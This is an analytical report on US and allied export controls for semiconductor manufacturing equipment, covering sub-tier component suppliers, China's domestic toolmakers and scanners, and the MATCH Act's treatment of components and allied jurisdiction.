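Suppose an American contract manufacturer has a subsidiary in Penang that builds gas panels to a Californian toolmaker's design. One panel fits only an older model of etcher and falls under 3B991. Its flow controllers come from the United States and its valves from Japan, and its control board contains chips from a Taiwanese fab that uses American machines. Each supplier ships directly to Penang.

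Unlike the implanters in South Korea, this panel is foreign-made. It falls under US law if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, or if the footnote 5 rule covers the sale. The Californian drawings alone do not bring it under US law, because the older foreign direct product rule that depends on American technology covers goods controlled for national security, and 3B991 is not a national security entry.

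The contract manufacturer might send the panel to any of three customers:

| | Toolmaker's plant in Singapore | Chinese fab, as a spare part | Chinese toolmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible exporter | Contract manufacturer for the panel, toolmaker for the finished etcher | Toolmaker as seller, contract manufacturer as shipper | Contract manufacturer |
| American licence | Normally none | Depends on the fab and the panel's American content | Depends on the buyer and the panel's American content |
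| Malaysian permit | None if the panel is unlisted | None, unless there is a link to weapons of mass destruction | None, unless there is a link to weapons of mass destruction |
| What the contract manufacturer knows | The part number and the Singapore address | Usually the fab's name and address | The toolmaker, but often not its customer |

#### To the toolmaker's plant in Singapore

The contract manufacturer normally handles the export from Malaysia, although some contracts let the toolmaker collect the goods at the factory and export them itself. Once the panel is part of an etcher, the toolmaker must determine whether it can sell that machine to a fab in China.

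The contract manufacturer usually sees only a part number, a quantity and a delivery date. The toolmaker may not know the final customer yet either, since it often orders panels before assigning them to particular machines. But if the order states that the panel is for an etcher that a footnote 5 fab has bought, the footnote 5 rule could apply to the shipment from Penang to Singapore. The rule covers parts for equipment that such a company has ordered.

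#### To a Chinese fab

A fab with a broken gas panel needs a replacement quickly, so the toolmaker may ask the contract manufacturer to send one directly from Penang. The toolmaker remains responsible for the sale even though it never handles the panel. In the Applied Materials case, BIS held the American parent responsible for causing shipments from its Korean subsidiary.

If the fab has a footnote 5 mark or makes advanced logic or DRAM, the panel needs an American licence regardless of its American content. If the fab is on the Entity List without the mark and makes only older chips, the panel needs a licence when its controlled American content exceeds 25 per cent, but may not need one below that level. An unlisted fab that makes only older chips can generally buy the panel without a licence.

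The contract manufacturer can check the name on the delivery label against the Entity List, but finding out what the fab makes is much harder. Even the large toolmakers had conflicting information about Hua Hong's Fab 6, as the letters of April 2026 showed. If the toolmaker keeps its spares in a warehouse in Shanghai, the contract manufacturer may know only the warehouse's address.

#### To a Chinese toolmaker

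The Californian toolmaker owns the design and would normally forbid this sale. If it allowed the sale, the contract manufacturer would be both seller and exporter, and no American toolmaker would be responsible for checking the next customer.

If the panel's controlled American content exceeds 25 per cent, the contract manufacturer needs a US licence to supply any Chinese toolmaker that will build the panel into its machines. Otherwise, it needs one if the buyer has a footnote 5 mark or if the manufacturer knows that a footnote 5 company has ordered the machine. So it may be able to sell a panel of American design to some Chinese toolmakers without a licence from either government. It would still have to be careful with the drawings, which remain under US jurisdiction wherever they are sent.

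Small changes to the facts would alter these answers. If the panel fitted only an advanced etcher controlled under 3B001, the American drawings would probably bring it under the older foreign direct product rule, and every sale to China would need a licence. If the toolmaker sent nearly all the parts from California as a kit for one customer, BIS could treat the finished panel as American, as it did with the implanters. Any sale to a company on the Entity List would then need a licence, even if workers in Penang did most of the assembly.

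Malaysian officials would learn little from any of these shipments. The 2010 bill requires companies to keep a special register of strategic goods if they have a permit or are registered as brokers. An unlisted panel is shipped with ordinary customs documents, which give its recipient and value but don't have to identify the etcher or the fab that will use it.

### Who can check the final customer

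Ultra Clean has told its investors that US export rules apply to its plants in Asia. Compliance is difficult for a contract manufacturer like Ultra Clean, partly because the information it needs is spread across companies.

The toolmaker knows which machines use a panel, so it can judge whether the panel is "specially designed" for one of them. It also has the best information about the fab. The contract manufacturer often buys the parts and knows their cost and origin, which the toolmaker needs for the 25 per cent calculation. Each company needs the other's information to classify the panel and check the sale reliably.

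A toolmaker may be reluctant to name its customers to a contract manufacturer that also works for its rivals. It can instead confirm in writing that the panel needs no licence or that the toolmaker has obtained one. This statement is useful, but the contract manufacturer cannot rely on it after seeing clear evidence that it is wrong. US rules also require exporters to keep their records for five years.

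Malaysia encourages companies to set up formal compliance programmes. A company needs one to obtain permits that cover several shipments, and MITI expects it to include customer screening, staff training, record keeping and audits. Makers of listed goods therefore have a good reason to set one up, but a manufacturer whose gas panels need no Malaysian permit has much less reason, even if some of its sales fall under US law.

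The Applied Materials settlement also does little to cover contractors. The company must continue to train its own employees and those of the businesses it owns or controls, which include its Korean subsidiary but not independent contractors such as Global Engineering. The audits could reveal the contractors' work, because they must cover all exports of chipmaking equipment to China that fall under US rules. But if Applied Materials again wrongly classed a machine as foreign, an auditor who checked only the shipments the company considered American would miss it. The auditor would also need to check the shipments the company had excluded, including where their parts came from.

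## Foreign parts in Chinese-made machines

Chinese toolmakers need the same kinds of pumps, valves, flow controllers and generators as their American competitors. Naura and AMEC, two of the largest, make etchers and deposition machines, while Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) makes lithography scanners. Until October 2022, American suppliers could generally sell these companies parts and expert advice, according to CSIS. Section 744.23 and the Entity List now block most of those sales, but Japanese and European suppliers can still make many of them.

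### McGuire's claim and the allied rules

McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that American allies had not restricted exports to Chinese toolmakers. He said the only components from allied countries that needed a licence for export to China were those "specially designed for tools that are controlled country-wide". The Japanese and European lists do not single out China, but the items on them still need a licence to be shipped there.

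Japanese and European suppliers can generally sell standard parts, such as ordinary vacuum pumps, to Naura without a licence. The footnote 5 rule does not block these sales because the United States exempts the suppliers' home countries.

The gap is smaller for parts made for one kind of advanced machine, because allied lists define machines by their performance, regardless of who builds them. A Japanese company would probably need a licence to export a light source designed for a Chinese immersion scanner. A German company might not need a licence to export a lens for such a scanner if the scanner's overlay was too poor for it to be on the EU's list. In November 2025, the month McGuire testified, the EU also added parts specially designed for some advanced etchers and deposition machines.

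A few parts need a licence for reasons unrelated to chips. The EU and Japan control many precise pressure gauges because uranium enrichment plants use them, and some gauges in chipmaking machines are covered by the same controls. Officials reviewing a sale to Naura would mainly ask whether the gauge might end up in a nuclear programme, so the controls do little to hold back a toolmaker.

McGuire's claim therefore holds for most of the parts in an etcher, but much less for a scanner's optics and light source. How much the gap helps Chinese toolmakers depends on which parts they still buy abroad and whether Chinese companies could supply them instead.

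### Where the parts come from

Naura and AMEC do not publish a breakdown of their parts by country, so outsiders cannot say how much of an AMEC etcher is Japanese. The best evidence covers the wider Chinese market for subsystems. Yole Group's *Revolutionizing China's semiconductor supply chain*, a market analysis from about 2024, describes Chinese companies gradually replacing foreign suppliers. Yole expected price competition to spread to wafer-handling robots, vacuum pumps and the units that clean exhaust gas. It also expected leading suppliers from outside the United States, such as VAT, Horiba and the Swiss gauge maker Inficon, to remain strong in China in the medium term, along with other foreign companies whose parts work close to the wafer.

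This division makes technical sense. A toolmaker can compensate for a mediocre pump in the basement by servicing it more often or installing a larger one, but a valve that sheds particles into the chamber or a flow controller that drifts ruins chips. However, Yole's assessment is about two years old and does not show what any particular toolmaker buys.

SMEE makes the boldest claim to independence. In November 2026 it said that the core systems of its dry scanners, including the lenses, wafer stages and alignment sensors, were fully under Chinese control, according to Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*. It did not list the laser among these systems. SMEE also said its machines had processed more than 10 million wafers. Global Times is a state newspaper, and no independent source has confirmed the figure. The scanners use light of 365 or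 248 nanometres, so their optics are easier to build than those of an immersion scanner.

More is known about an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company that grew out of the toolmaker SiCarrier. SiCarrier reportedly has close ties to Huawei, which denies any affiliation. SMIC was already testing the scanner in September 2025, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025).

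In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025, according to Hartware's *China startet Serienfertigung eigener DUV-Lithographiesysteme* (2026).

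Hartware adds that most of the Chinese scanner's components were Chinese, but some key ones still came from Japan. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, a Ukrainian summary of the same report, attributes the low output in 2026 to delays at local suppliers. If that is correct, the Chinese parts were delaying production more than the Japanese ones. The accounts do not name the Japanese parts, so it is unclear whether they needed a Japanese licence.

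In September, however, the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng would make 12 scanners by the end of 2026 and that its machines used projection lenses from Zeiss, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Zeiss said it sold lithography optics only to ASML. The newspaper's sources thought the lenses might have come from China's second-hand market. The July and September reports may describe different versions of the scanner, since Yuliangsheng is developing several prototypes and only some reportedly depend on foreign parts.

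The table lists the published claims about individual subsystems.

| Subsystem | Machine | Reported origin | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection lens | Yuliangsheng immersion scanner | Zeiss, possibly second-hand | TrendForce, after the Financial Times, September 2026 |
| Light source | Yuliangsheng prototypes | Foreign in some of them | TrendForce, September 2026 |
| Unnamed key components | Immersion scanners entering production | Japan | Hartware, July 2026 |
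| Light source | SMEE immersion scanner, still in customer tests | RSLaser, Beijing | TrendForce, after a post on East Money, September 2026 |
| Lens, stages and sensors | SMEE dry scanner | China | SMEE, in Global Times, November 2026 |
| Valves, flow controllers and gauges | Chinese market in general | Foreign suppliers still strong | Yole Group, about 2024 |
| Pumps, robots and exhaust treatment | Chinese market in general | Growing Chinese competition expected | Yole Group, about 2024 |

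The lens is the hardest of these to replace. Huawei's investment arm and a fund it backs have both invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a maker of high-precision optics. Huawei's arm has also invested in RSLaser, which competes with Gigaphoton and Cymer in light sources. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan, who describes Huawei's part in the scanner effort as "a project management role". Before Huawei, no company had the money and influence to make a fab commit to an untested Chinese scanner.

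The Zeiss lenses are a poor example of McGuire's loophole. Germany already controls lenses specially designed for ASML's more precise immersion scanners. If Yuliangsheng's lenses came from machines or spares already in China, a ban on selling parts to Chinese toolmakers would not have kept the company from getting them, because no new export took place. Second-hand lenses might be enough for a dozen prototypes, but they could hardly sustain a factory that builds 20 scanners a year, because the supply depends on how many old machines and spares their owners give up.

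It is also unclear how good the scanner is, since its overlay and hourly output are not public. According to TrendForce, fabs are testing it on less complex chips, while Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* reports that SMIC is using multiple exposures to make 7-nanometre-class chips. Techzine also cites a UBS estimate that Chinese lithography is roughly where ASML was in 2004, which fits McGuire's view that an all-Chinese fab could make 90-nanometre chips.

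Forecasters do not expect a competitive Chinese machine soon. According to bin.ua, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects Chinese fabs to adopt domestic immersion scanners commercially in the mid-2030s. The headline of James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gives 2038 for the first viable Chinese scanner capable of 7-nanometre chips. James also says that Chinese suppliers hold under 1 per cent of the market for the light-sensitive resist used in immersion lithography, so a fab with a Chinese scanner would still depend on imported materials.

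### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese government project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV scanner. The account, which Daily Sabah published as *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), relies mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. They said a team of former ASML engineers had finished the machine in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's technology. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip.

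The project reportedly took parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand. Two sources said it also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon told Reuters it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. Around 100 recent graduates were taking apart and reassembling components from deep-ultraviolet and EUV machines.

Some industry experts think that parts, rather than a complete ASML scanner, reached China, and the work on EUV components fits that view. The Reuters account does not show which EUV components the project has.

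Optics are again the main weakness. The two sources said the prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers could not obtain optics like those from Zeiss. A Chinese research institute in Changchun made the prototype operational by getting the light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work.

The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. Chinese engineers already know that the technology works and roughly how, but they lack the suppliers that developed it with ASML. A machine built partly from salvaged components is also hard to reproduce.

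In October 2026, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, presented a prototype EUV light source and claimed that 90 per cent of its components were Chinese. It promised a commercial version within three to five years, but *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the prototype performs far below commercial requirements. The 90 per cent figure may also mean little. If it is a count of components, a bolt counts as much as a mirror, and the remaining 10 per cent could include every part that is difficult to make.

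The Korean experts Jo interviewed doubt that China can build a viable EUV scanner within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University recalled that China had announced a 193-nanometre scanner some years earlier, and said he had not yet heard of it being used in mass production. He suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its controls are futile. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University thinks state-funded researchers need to show results and attract more money. The managers of the Shenzhen project tried to keep it secret, so neither motive explains it.

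### The case for controlling parts

The House Select Committee on the CCP drew a conclusion similar to McGuire's from its sales data. According to its report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, restrictions on named companies affect those companies but have not done enough to stop China from advancing its own chipmaking. The committee wants controls to cover all of China and to include components.

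The best statistical support comes from CSIS, which collected data on research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. Spending had grown very quickly since 2015, but growth slowed somewhat after 2021. One possible explanation, according to CSIS, is that the controls of 2018 to 2020 made China more determined to build its own machines but still let toolmakers buy American parts and advice. The controls of 2022 and 2023 then made those parts and advice harder to get.

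CSIS considers it equally plausible that the slowdown occurred because Chinese fabs were stockpiling foreign machines in case of further controls and temporarily needed fewer Chinese ones. The data also omit SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which do not publish such figures. The slowdown is compatible with McGuire's argument but is weak evidence for it.

Component controls would also be hard to enforce because other industries buy many of the same parts. At the hearing where McGuire testified, Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, urged Congress to help the Bureau of Industry and Security hire more technical experts and Mandarin speakers, according to Medill on the Hill.

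### The case that controls created the market

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly under the controls. Naura's revenue rose from 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 to 27.14 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, according to index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*. AMEC's revenue more than quintupled between 2020 and 2025. Deutsche Bank expects Naura, AMEC, Piotech and ACM Research each to earn more than $1 billion in 2026 and together to take 25 to 30 per cent of the Chinese market, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026). Excluding lithography and measuring instruments, the Chinese share could approach 40 per cent.

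Estimates for 2023 put Chinese toolmakers' combined share between 9.6 and 15 per cent. The definitions differ, so the exact increase is uncertain, but it is too large for those differences to explain. The increase is also uneven across types of machine. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that between 2019 and 2024 China's market share rose by eight percentage points both in dry etching and in the machines that polish wafers flat. Lithography remained the main constraint.

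Critics of the controls think American policy caused much of this growth. An analysis on The Republic of Agora (2024), a site that republishes policy papers, describes how Chinese fabs "design out" American machines because they no longer trust the supply. Some of the business goes to Chinese toolmakers and some to companies in third countries. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* makes a similar argument about buyers of older chips, but also mentions pressure from the Chinese government and the improving quality of Chinese products.

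The controls may have solved Chinese toolmakers' problem of finding fabs to test their machines. A new machine needs years of testing in a working fab, with engineers correcting faults as they appear. An older study, CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, found that Chinese toolmakers struggled to find fabs willing to do this. A fab that could buy from Lam had no reason to risk its wafers on an unproven etcher. Lin argues that the restrictions now push Chinese fabs to work with domestic suppliers, which gives those suppliers the practical experience they lacked.

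Foreign chipmakers may also be growing more willing to use Chinese equipment. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that Samsung and SK Hynix had been testing AMEC's etchers for possible use in their Chinese plants. The tests reportedly began about two years earlier. Samsung denied having tested AMEC equipment for its Chinese factory or considered doing so. SK Hynix declined to comment.

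In 2023 the United States allowed the two companies' Chinese plants to import certain controlled equipment without individual licences. It revoked this permission in 2025 and later replaced it with an annual licence for 2026. According to the sources, both companies feared that Washington might also restrict repairs and replacement parts for machines they already owned, so they wanted Chinese machines as a reserve for maintaining and upgrading existing lines. Neither had decided to use them more widely.

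If the tests took place, price may have been a reason for them as well as fear of controls. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights says Chinese machines can cost 20 to 30 per cent less than comparable foreign ones. Samsung and SK Hynix could also have some confidence in AMEC's equipment because Yangtze Memory, a Chinese maker of flash memory, already uses it.

CSIS gives several reasons to doubt that the controls were the main cause of China's progress. In 2015, before the modern controls, the Chinese government set a target of making half of its equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips at home by 2020. Naura, a leading maker of machines for producing both chips and solar cells, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. China also came to dominate the production of solar cells and the machines that make them, although the United States had not restricted exports of that equipment.

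The prospect of controls alone nevertheless had some effect. In 2019 Yangtze Memory and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology from its production, before any significant American control applied to the company. A promise not to tighten the rules might not reverse such a decision, because the chipmaker would have to believe that the promise would hold for the whole life of its machines.

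### Separating the two explanations

The two sides are partly arguing about different controls. Banning sales of American etchers to Chinese fabs increases demand for Chinese etchers, while banning sales of valves to Chinese toolmakers makes those etchers harder to build. The reported AMEC tests are evidence about restrictions on machines and their upkeep, but we can infer little from them about what would happen if AMEC lost its Japanese suppliers. Restricting machines while leaving most foreign parts available is probably the best combination for a Chinese toolmaker, which supports McGuire's case for restricting parts too.

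However, a ban on allied parts would also create customers for Chinese part makers, just as the ban on machines did for Chinese toolmakers. Fujian Zhiqi would probably need many years to match Zeiss, but Chinese pump makers are already competing on price. A ban on ordinary pumps and robots might delay production by a year or two while toolmakers test replacements, or less if they stockpile parts first. A lasting delay seems plausible mainly for optics and for precise parts close to the wafer. Allied rules already cover much of the optics, so most of the additional effect would come from valves, flow controllers and similar parts.

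Revenue figures cannot settle the matter. Both sides expect Chinese toolmakers to grow under the present rules, one because foreign parts remain available and the other because fabs have lost access to American machines. Better evidence would come from the following sources:

- **Suppliers' sales records.** If Horiba, VAT and their competitors sold far more to Chinese toolmakers after American suppliers had to stop, this would show that allied parts filled the gap. Trade statistics are a weaker substitute, because they rarely identify pumps and valves as chipmaking parts.
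- **Performance in fabs.** Maintenance logs could show whether Chinese machines broke down more often, or ruined more wafers, after a toolmaker replaced an American part with a Chinese one.
- **Differences between toolmakers.** The United States put Naura on the Entity List in December 2024 but left AMEC off at the time. If lost parts matter, Naura should have had longer delivery times or more redesigns than AMEC, although section 744.23 restricted sales of listed parts to both.
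- **Differences between fabs.** Some Chinese fabs that make older chips could still buy most American machines freely. If they switched to Chinese machines as quickly as the restricted fabs did, price and government pressure would explain more of the growth than the controls do.

Toolmakers and fabs hold most of these records and have little reason to publish them. A new ban on allied parts, such as the one Congress is considering, would be a more direct test, but Chinese toolmakers have had ample warning and may already have stocked up. If so, production could continue normally for a year or more even if the ban eventually worked.

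## The MATCH Act and its treatment of components

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would restrict sales to China of machines and parts from allied countries. By early December 2026 it was close to becoming law as part of the annual US defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed it for the first time on 3 December, together with other chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In a Bloomberg report the next day, Eastland wrote that Scott's approval was the last one the negotiators needed. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

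The negotiators had not yet released the final text, but Eastland's unnamed sources said it had changed little. The bill still begins with a period of talks with allies and then directs the administration to impose controls on companies abroad. The main concession allows ASML, with American permission, to service restricted scanners in China, which earlier provisions would have prevented.

Michael Baumgartner, the bill's sponsor in the House, had already dropped the policy of denying all servicing licences from his text in April. The final bill therefore probably resembles the amendment he offered to the House's defence bill in June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), though the negotiators may have changed the deadlines or the provisions on parts.

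### From a review to American jurisdiction

Under the June amendment, the Commerce and State Departments would have 90 days to draw up a list of equipment and a list of plants. The equipment list would contain "key chokepoint" machines and components, meaning those that no "country of concern" makes in high volume and at comparable quality. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the State Department could add others. The plant list would cover Chinese plants that make advanced-node chips, the restricted plants of SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and Yangtze Memory, and every plant of a Chinese toolmaker.

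Talks with allies would start as soon as the bill became law. The United States would ask each country that makes listed equipment to adopt three measures:

- a country-wide control on listed equipment, with a presumption of denial
- a licence requirement, also with a presumption of denial, for almost anything going to a listed plant
- a licence requirement for servicing at those plants

Allies would have 240 days to match the restrictions, or until August 2027 if the president signs the bill in December. The Commerce Department would then have to impose the restrictions itself on exports from any supplier country that had not done so.

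It could do this directly by claiming jurisdiction over foreign machines, much as existing foreign direct product rules do, and removing the exemption that protects Japan, the Netherlands and 31 other countries. It could also restrict the use of essential components already under US jurisdiction. For example, it could forbid Cymer, in San Diego, from supplying light sources for scanners that ASML intends to sell to China. ASML would have to give up those sales or buy from Gigaphoton in Japan, if Japan allowed it.

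The Commerce Department already has the power to do much of what the bill would require, but it has so far preferred to let allied governments control exports from their own countries. The bill would oblige the department to use that power.

An ally could have the American controls lifted by adopting its own, but the United States would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its policy, including through everyday licensing decisions. The Netherlands already requires a licence for the 1980i scanner, but it would also have to refuse most applications.

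One clause of the MATCH Act provides that nothing in the section directs officials to adopt unilateral controls that allies do not match in practice. The clause is probably meant to protect American toolmakers from bearing restrictions alone, but a reluctant administration could cite it to justify doing less.

### What changed between April and June

The table compares the June amendment with the original versions, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

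| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lists due | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences for listed equipment | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Licences for servicing | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | No clear policy |
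| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a committee version of 20 April, made most of the changes that softened the bill. News reports in November still gave the deadline as 150 days, which is correct for the Senate bill but not for the House text.

The longer deadline would make a practical difference in Europe. EU member states agreed their last two rounds of chipmaking controls in May 2025 and April 2026, and each took effect in November of the same year. Both rounds took more than 150 days but less than 240, so the EU could probably add machines to its list in time. A near-ban on sales to particular Chinese companies would be much harder, because neither the EU nor Japan already has a rule for it.

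The ChinaTalk newsletter's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* predicts that the act will make chip controls "almost immutable". This is true only of the Senate bill, since the House versions expire after five years. Even after they expire, the Commerce Department could probably keep the same rules under its general powers.

The June amendment also omits Huawei and Hua Hong, which both April bills name. Hua Hong's Fab 6 would be on the plant list only if officials found that it makes advanced chips, a question the letters of April 2026 avoided.

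The April bills named several kinds of machine, including immersion scanners and cryogenic etchers, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures. The country-wide ban in the House text covers immersion scanners and everything in ECCNs 3B001 and 3B002. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that an amendment dropped the etchers and left immersion scanners as the only machines under the ban, which is too narrow a reading.

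For scanners, the June text refers to ECCN 3B993 but sets aside one of its parameters, apparently the overlay limit. It would then cover every immersion scanner, including the oldest models, which currently need no Dutch licence.

### Parts on the equipment list

Components listed in 3B001 and 3B002, mainly parts specially designed for advanced machines, would go on the equipment list automatically. For the less precise immersion scanners, the June text mentions only "equipment", so a lens that fits only those scanners would not be added automatically.

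Officials would also have to assess electrostatic chucks, deep-ultraviolet light sources, optics, lasers, impedance matching networks and "certain" radio-frequency generators. If they left one of these off the list, they would have to explain why to Congress and certify that the government had no information suggesting it belonged there. Certifying this for a whole category such as optics would be difficult, so officials would have a strong incentive to include at least some products from each category.

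Selling a listed component to any buyer in China would require a licence. This rule is reasonable for a scanner's lens, but generators also have many buyers outside the chip industry. Advanced Energy's Chinese sales could fall unless officials defined the controlled generators narrowly.

The MATCH Act's country-wide controls would not apply to shipments to existing plants in China that foreign companies own and operate. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly feared losing access to spare parts for such plants. The exception would protect them from the new controls, but not from existing American ones.

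The April committee version went much further on parts, automatically including subsystems, parts and components "incorporated into" machines that already needed a licence with a presumption of denial. Read literally, this clause would have put an ordinary vacuum pump on the list because a toolmaker uses it in an advanced etcher. The June amendment drops the clause.

The June text does not include valves, flow controllers or pumps among its examples, though officials could add them. Ordinary pumps might fail the test because Chinese companies increasingly make their own. Precise valves and flow controllers are better candidates for addition because Yole Group's market analysis found that foreign suppliers remained strong in those products.

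### Sales to Chinese toolmakers

The plant list would affect more suppliers than the equipment list, because it restricts ordinary parts as well as chokepoints. If Japan did not match the American controls, the Commerce Department would have to ban the export of every "applicable item" from Japan to Naura's plants. An applicable item is anything that is or could be made subject to US export rules, including any foreign product with a chip made using American technology. Flow controllers and pumps with electronic controllers contain such chips.

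The following sales show how the position of sub-tier suppliers would change.

| Sale | Present rules | If the exporting country does not match US controls |
|---|---|---|
| Horiba flow controller from Japan to Naura | Usually no licence | Prohibited |
| Edwards pump from Britain to AMEC | Usually no licence | Prohibited if it contains a chip |
| Lens from Germany to a Chinese scanner maker | German licence if specially designed for a listed scanner | Prohibited |
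| American company's generator from Malaysia to a toolmaker without a footnote 5 mark | Sometimes no licence | Prohibited |
| Gas panel from Malaysia to an American toolmaker's plant in Singapore | Normally no licence | Normally no licence |

If a country did match the controls, its own government would restrict the same sales. Either way, the bill would close most of the gap that McGuire described to Congress. It would also affect suppliers that never deal with Chinese toolmakers. VDL ETG, for instance, would lose orders for scanner modules if ASML sold fewer scanners to China.

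UA.News' *Premier Holandii nazwał amerykański projekt ustawy o chipach skrajnie nierozważnym*, which relays a Politico report, notes that the rules could reach Zeiss and Trumpf. Zeiss has much more to lose, because ASML's immersion scanners contain nothing from Trumpf.

Malaysia would find it hard to match the plant controls, because its law on unlisted goods covers only those linked to weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems. If it did not match them, a gas panel maker in Penang could come under American law for all its sales to Chinese toolmakers, even if its panels had little American content.

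### Tests without a definition

Several terms in the June amendment leave a supplier unsure whether the bill would cover its products.

- A part counts as a chokepoint only if no country of concern makes it in "high volume", but the text gives no number. The Senate bill uses "sufficient volumes" and defines this as enough to meet 75 per cent of current demand in all countries of concern.
- "Comparable" capabilities have no definition either. In the Senate bill, a Chinese machine is comparable if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use it as the market leader's. The reported, and partly disputed, tests of AMEC etchers by Samsung and SK Hynix would be relevant evidence.
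- The June text uses only "component", not "part", so a single piece such as a ceramic ring might not qualify.
- A "producer or manufacturer" of chipmaking equipment clearly includes Naura. It is less clear whether it includes RSLaser, which makes light sources for Chinese scanners. If it does not, a Japanese supplier might still sell RSLaser parts that it could no longer sell to SMEE.

The definition of a supplier country creates another gap, because a country counts only if it makes listed chokepoint equipment or components. If officials left a country's valves off the list and it made no listed items, its valve makers could keep selling to Chinese toolmakers. But one small company making one listed component would be enough for the whole country to count.

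### The case for closing allied gaps

The sponsors say that China should not be able to buy from US allies what it cannot buy from the United States or build itself. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) presents the bill as a way to close loopholes in servicing and in controls on particular companies. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, 2026) adds that China is subsidising chipmaking as it subsidised solar panels.

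The House committee's sales data partly support the sponsors' case, since allied toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese companies rose while American toolmakers' sales to them fell. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron can also still service machines in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, while Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA cannot. ChinaTalk adds that the US government has not substantially updated its equipment controls since December 2024, which helps explain why Congress wants to act itself.

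John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, argues that the bill would also help ASML in the long run. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), he told the Dutch newspaper FD that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market. Some evidence supports this, since Chinese engineers have reportedly taken ASML machines apart to learn how they work, but they can also do that with the machines they already own.

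The bill also has a commercial purpose. It bars the Commerce Department from extending the allies' deadline in a way that would "harm the technology leadership of United States companies" compared with their allied competitors. This gives allies a reason to suspect that the bill is partly meant to protect Lam and Applied Materials, though the security argument could still be right.

### Dutch and European objections

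The Dutch government objects mainly to another country making Dutch export decisions. It called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and might leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing on 25 November that his government was trying to stop the bill from passing.

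Other European governments have backed the Dutch. Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said that there was "no leakage" from Europe, which is hard to reconcile with the reports of Zeiss lenses in a Chinese scanner, even if the lenses came from the second-hand market. His claim also doesn't address the sponsors' main complaint, which is about sales that European law allows.

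The Dutch complaint that Washington restricts scanners while letting Nvidia sell AI processors to China is now somewhat weaker. The same defence package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which Eastland says would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia also said it had stopped selling its licensed H200 processors there.

#### The cost to ASML

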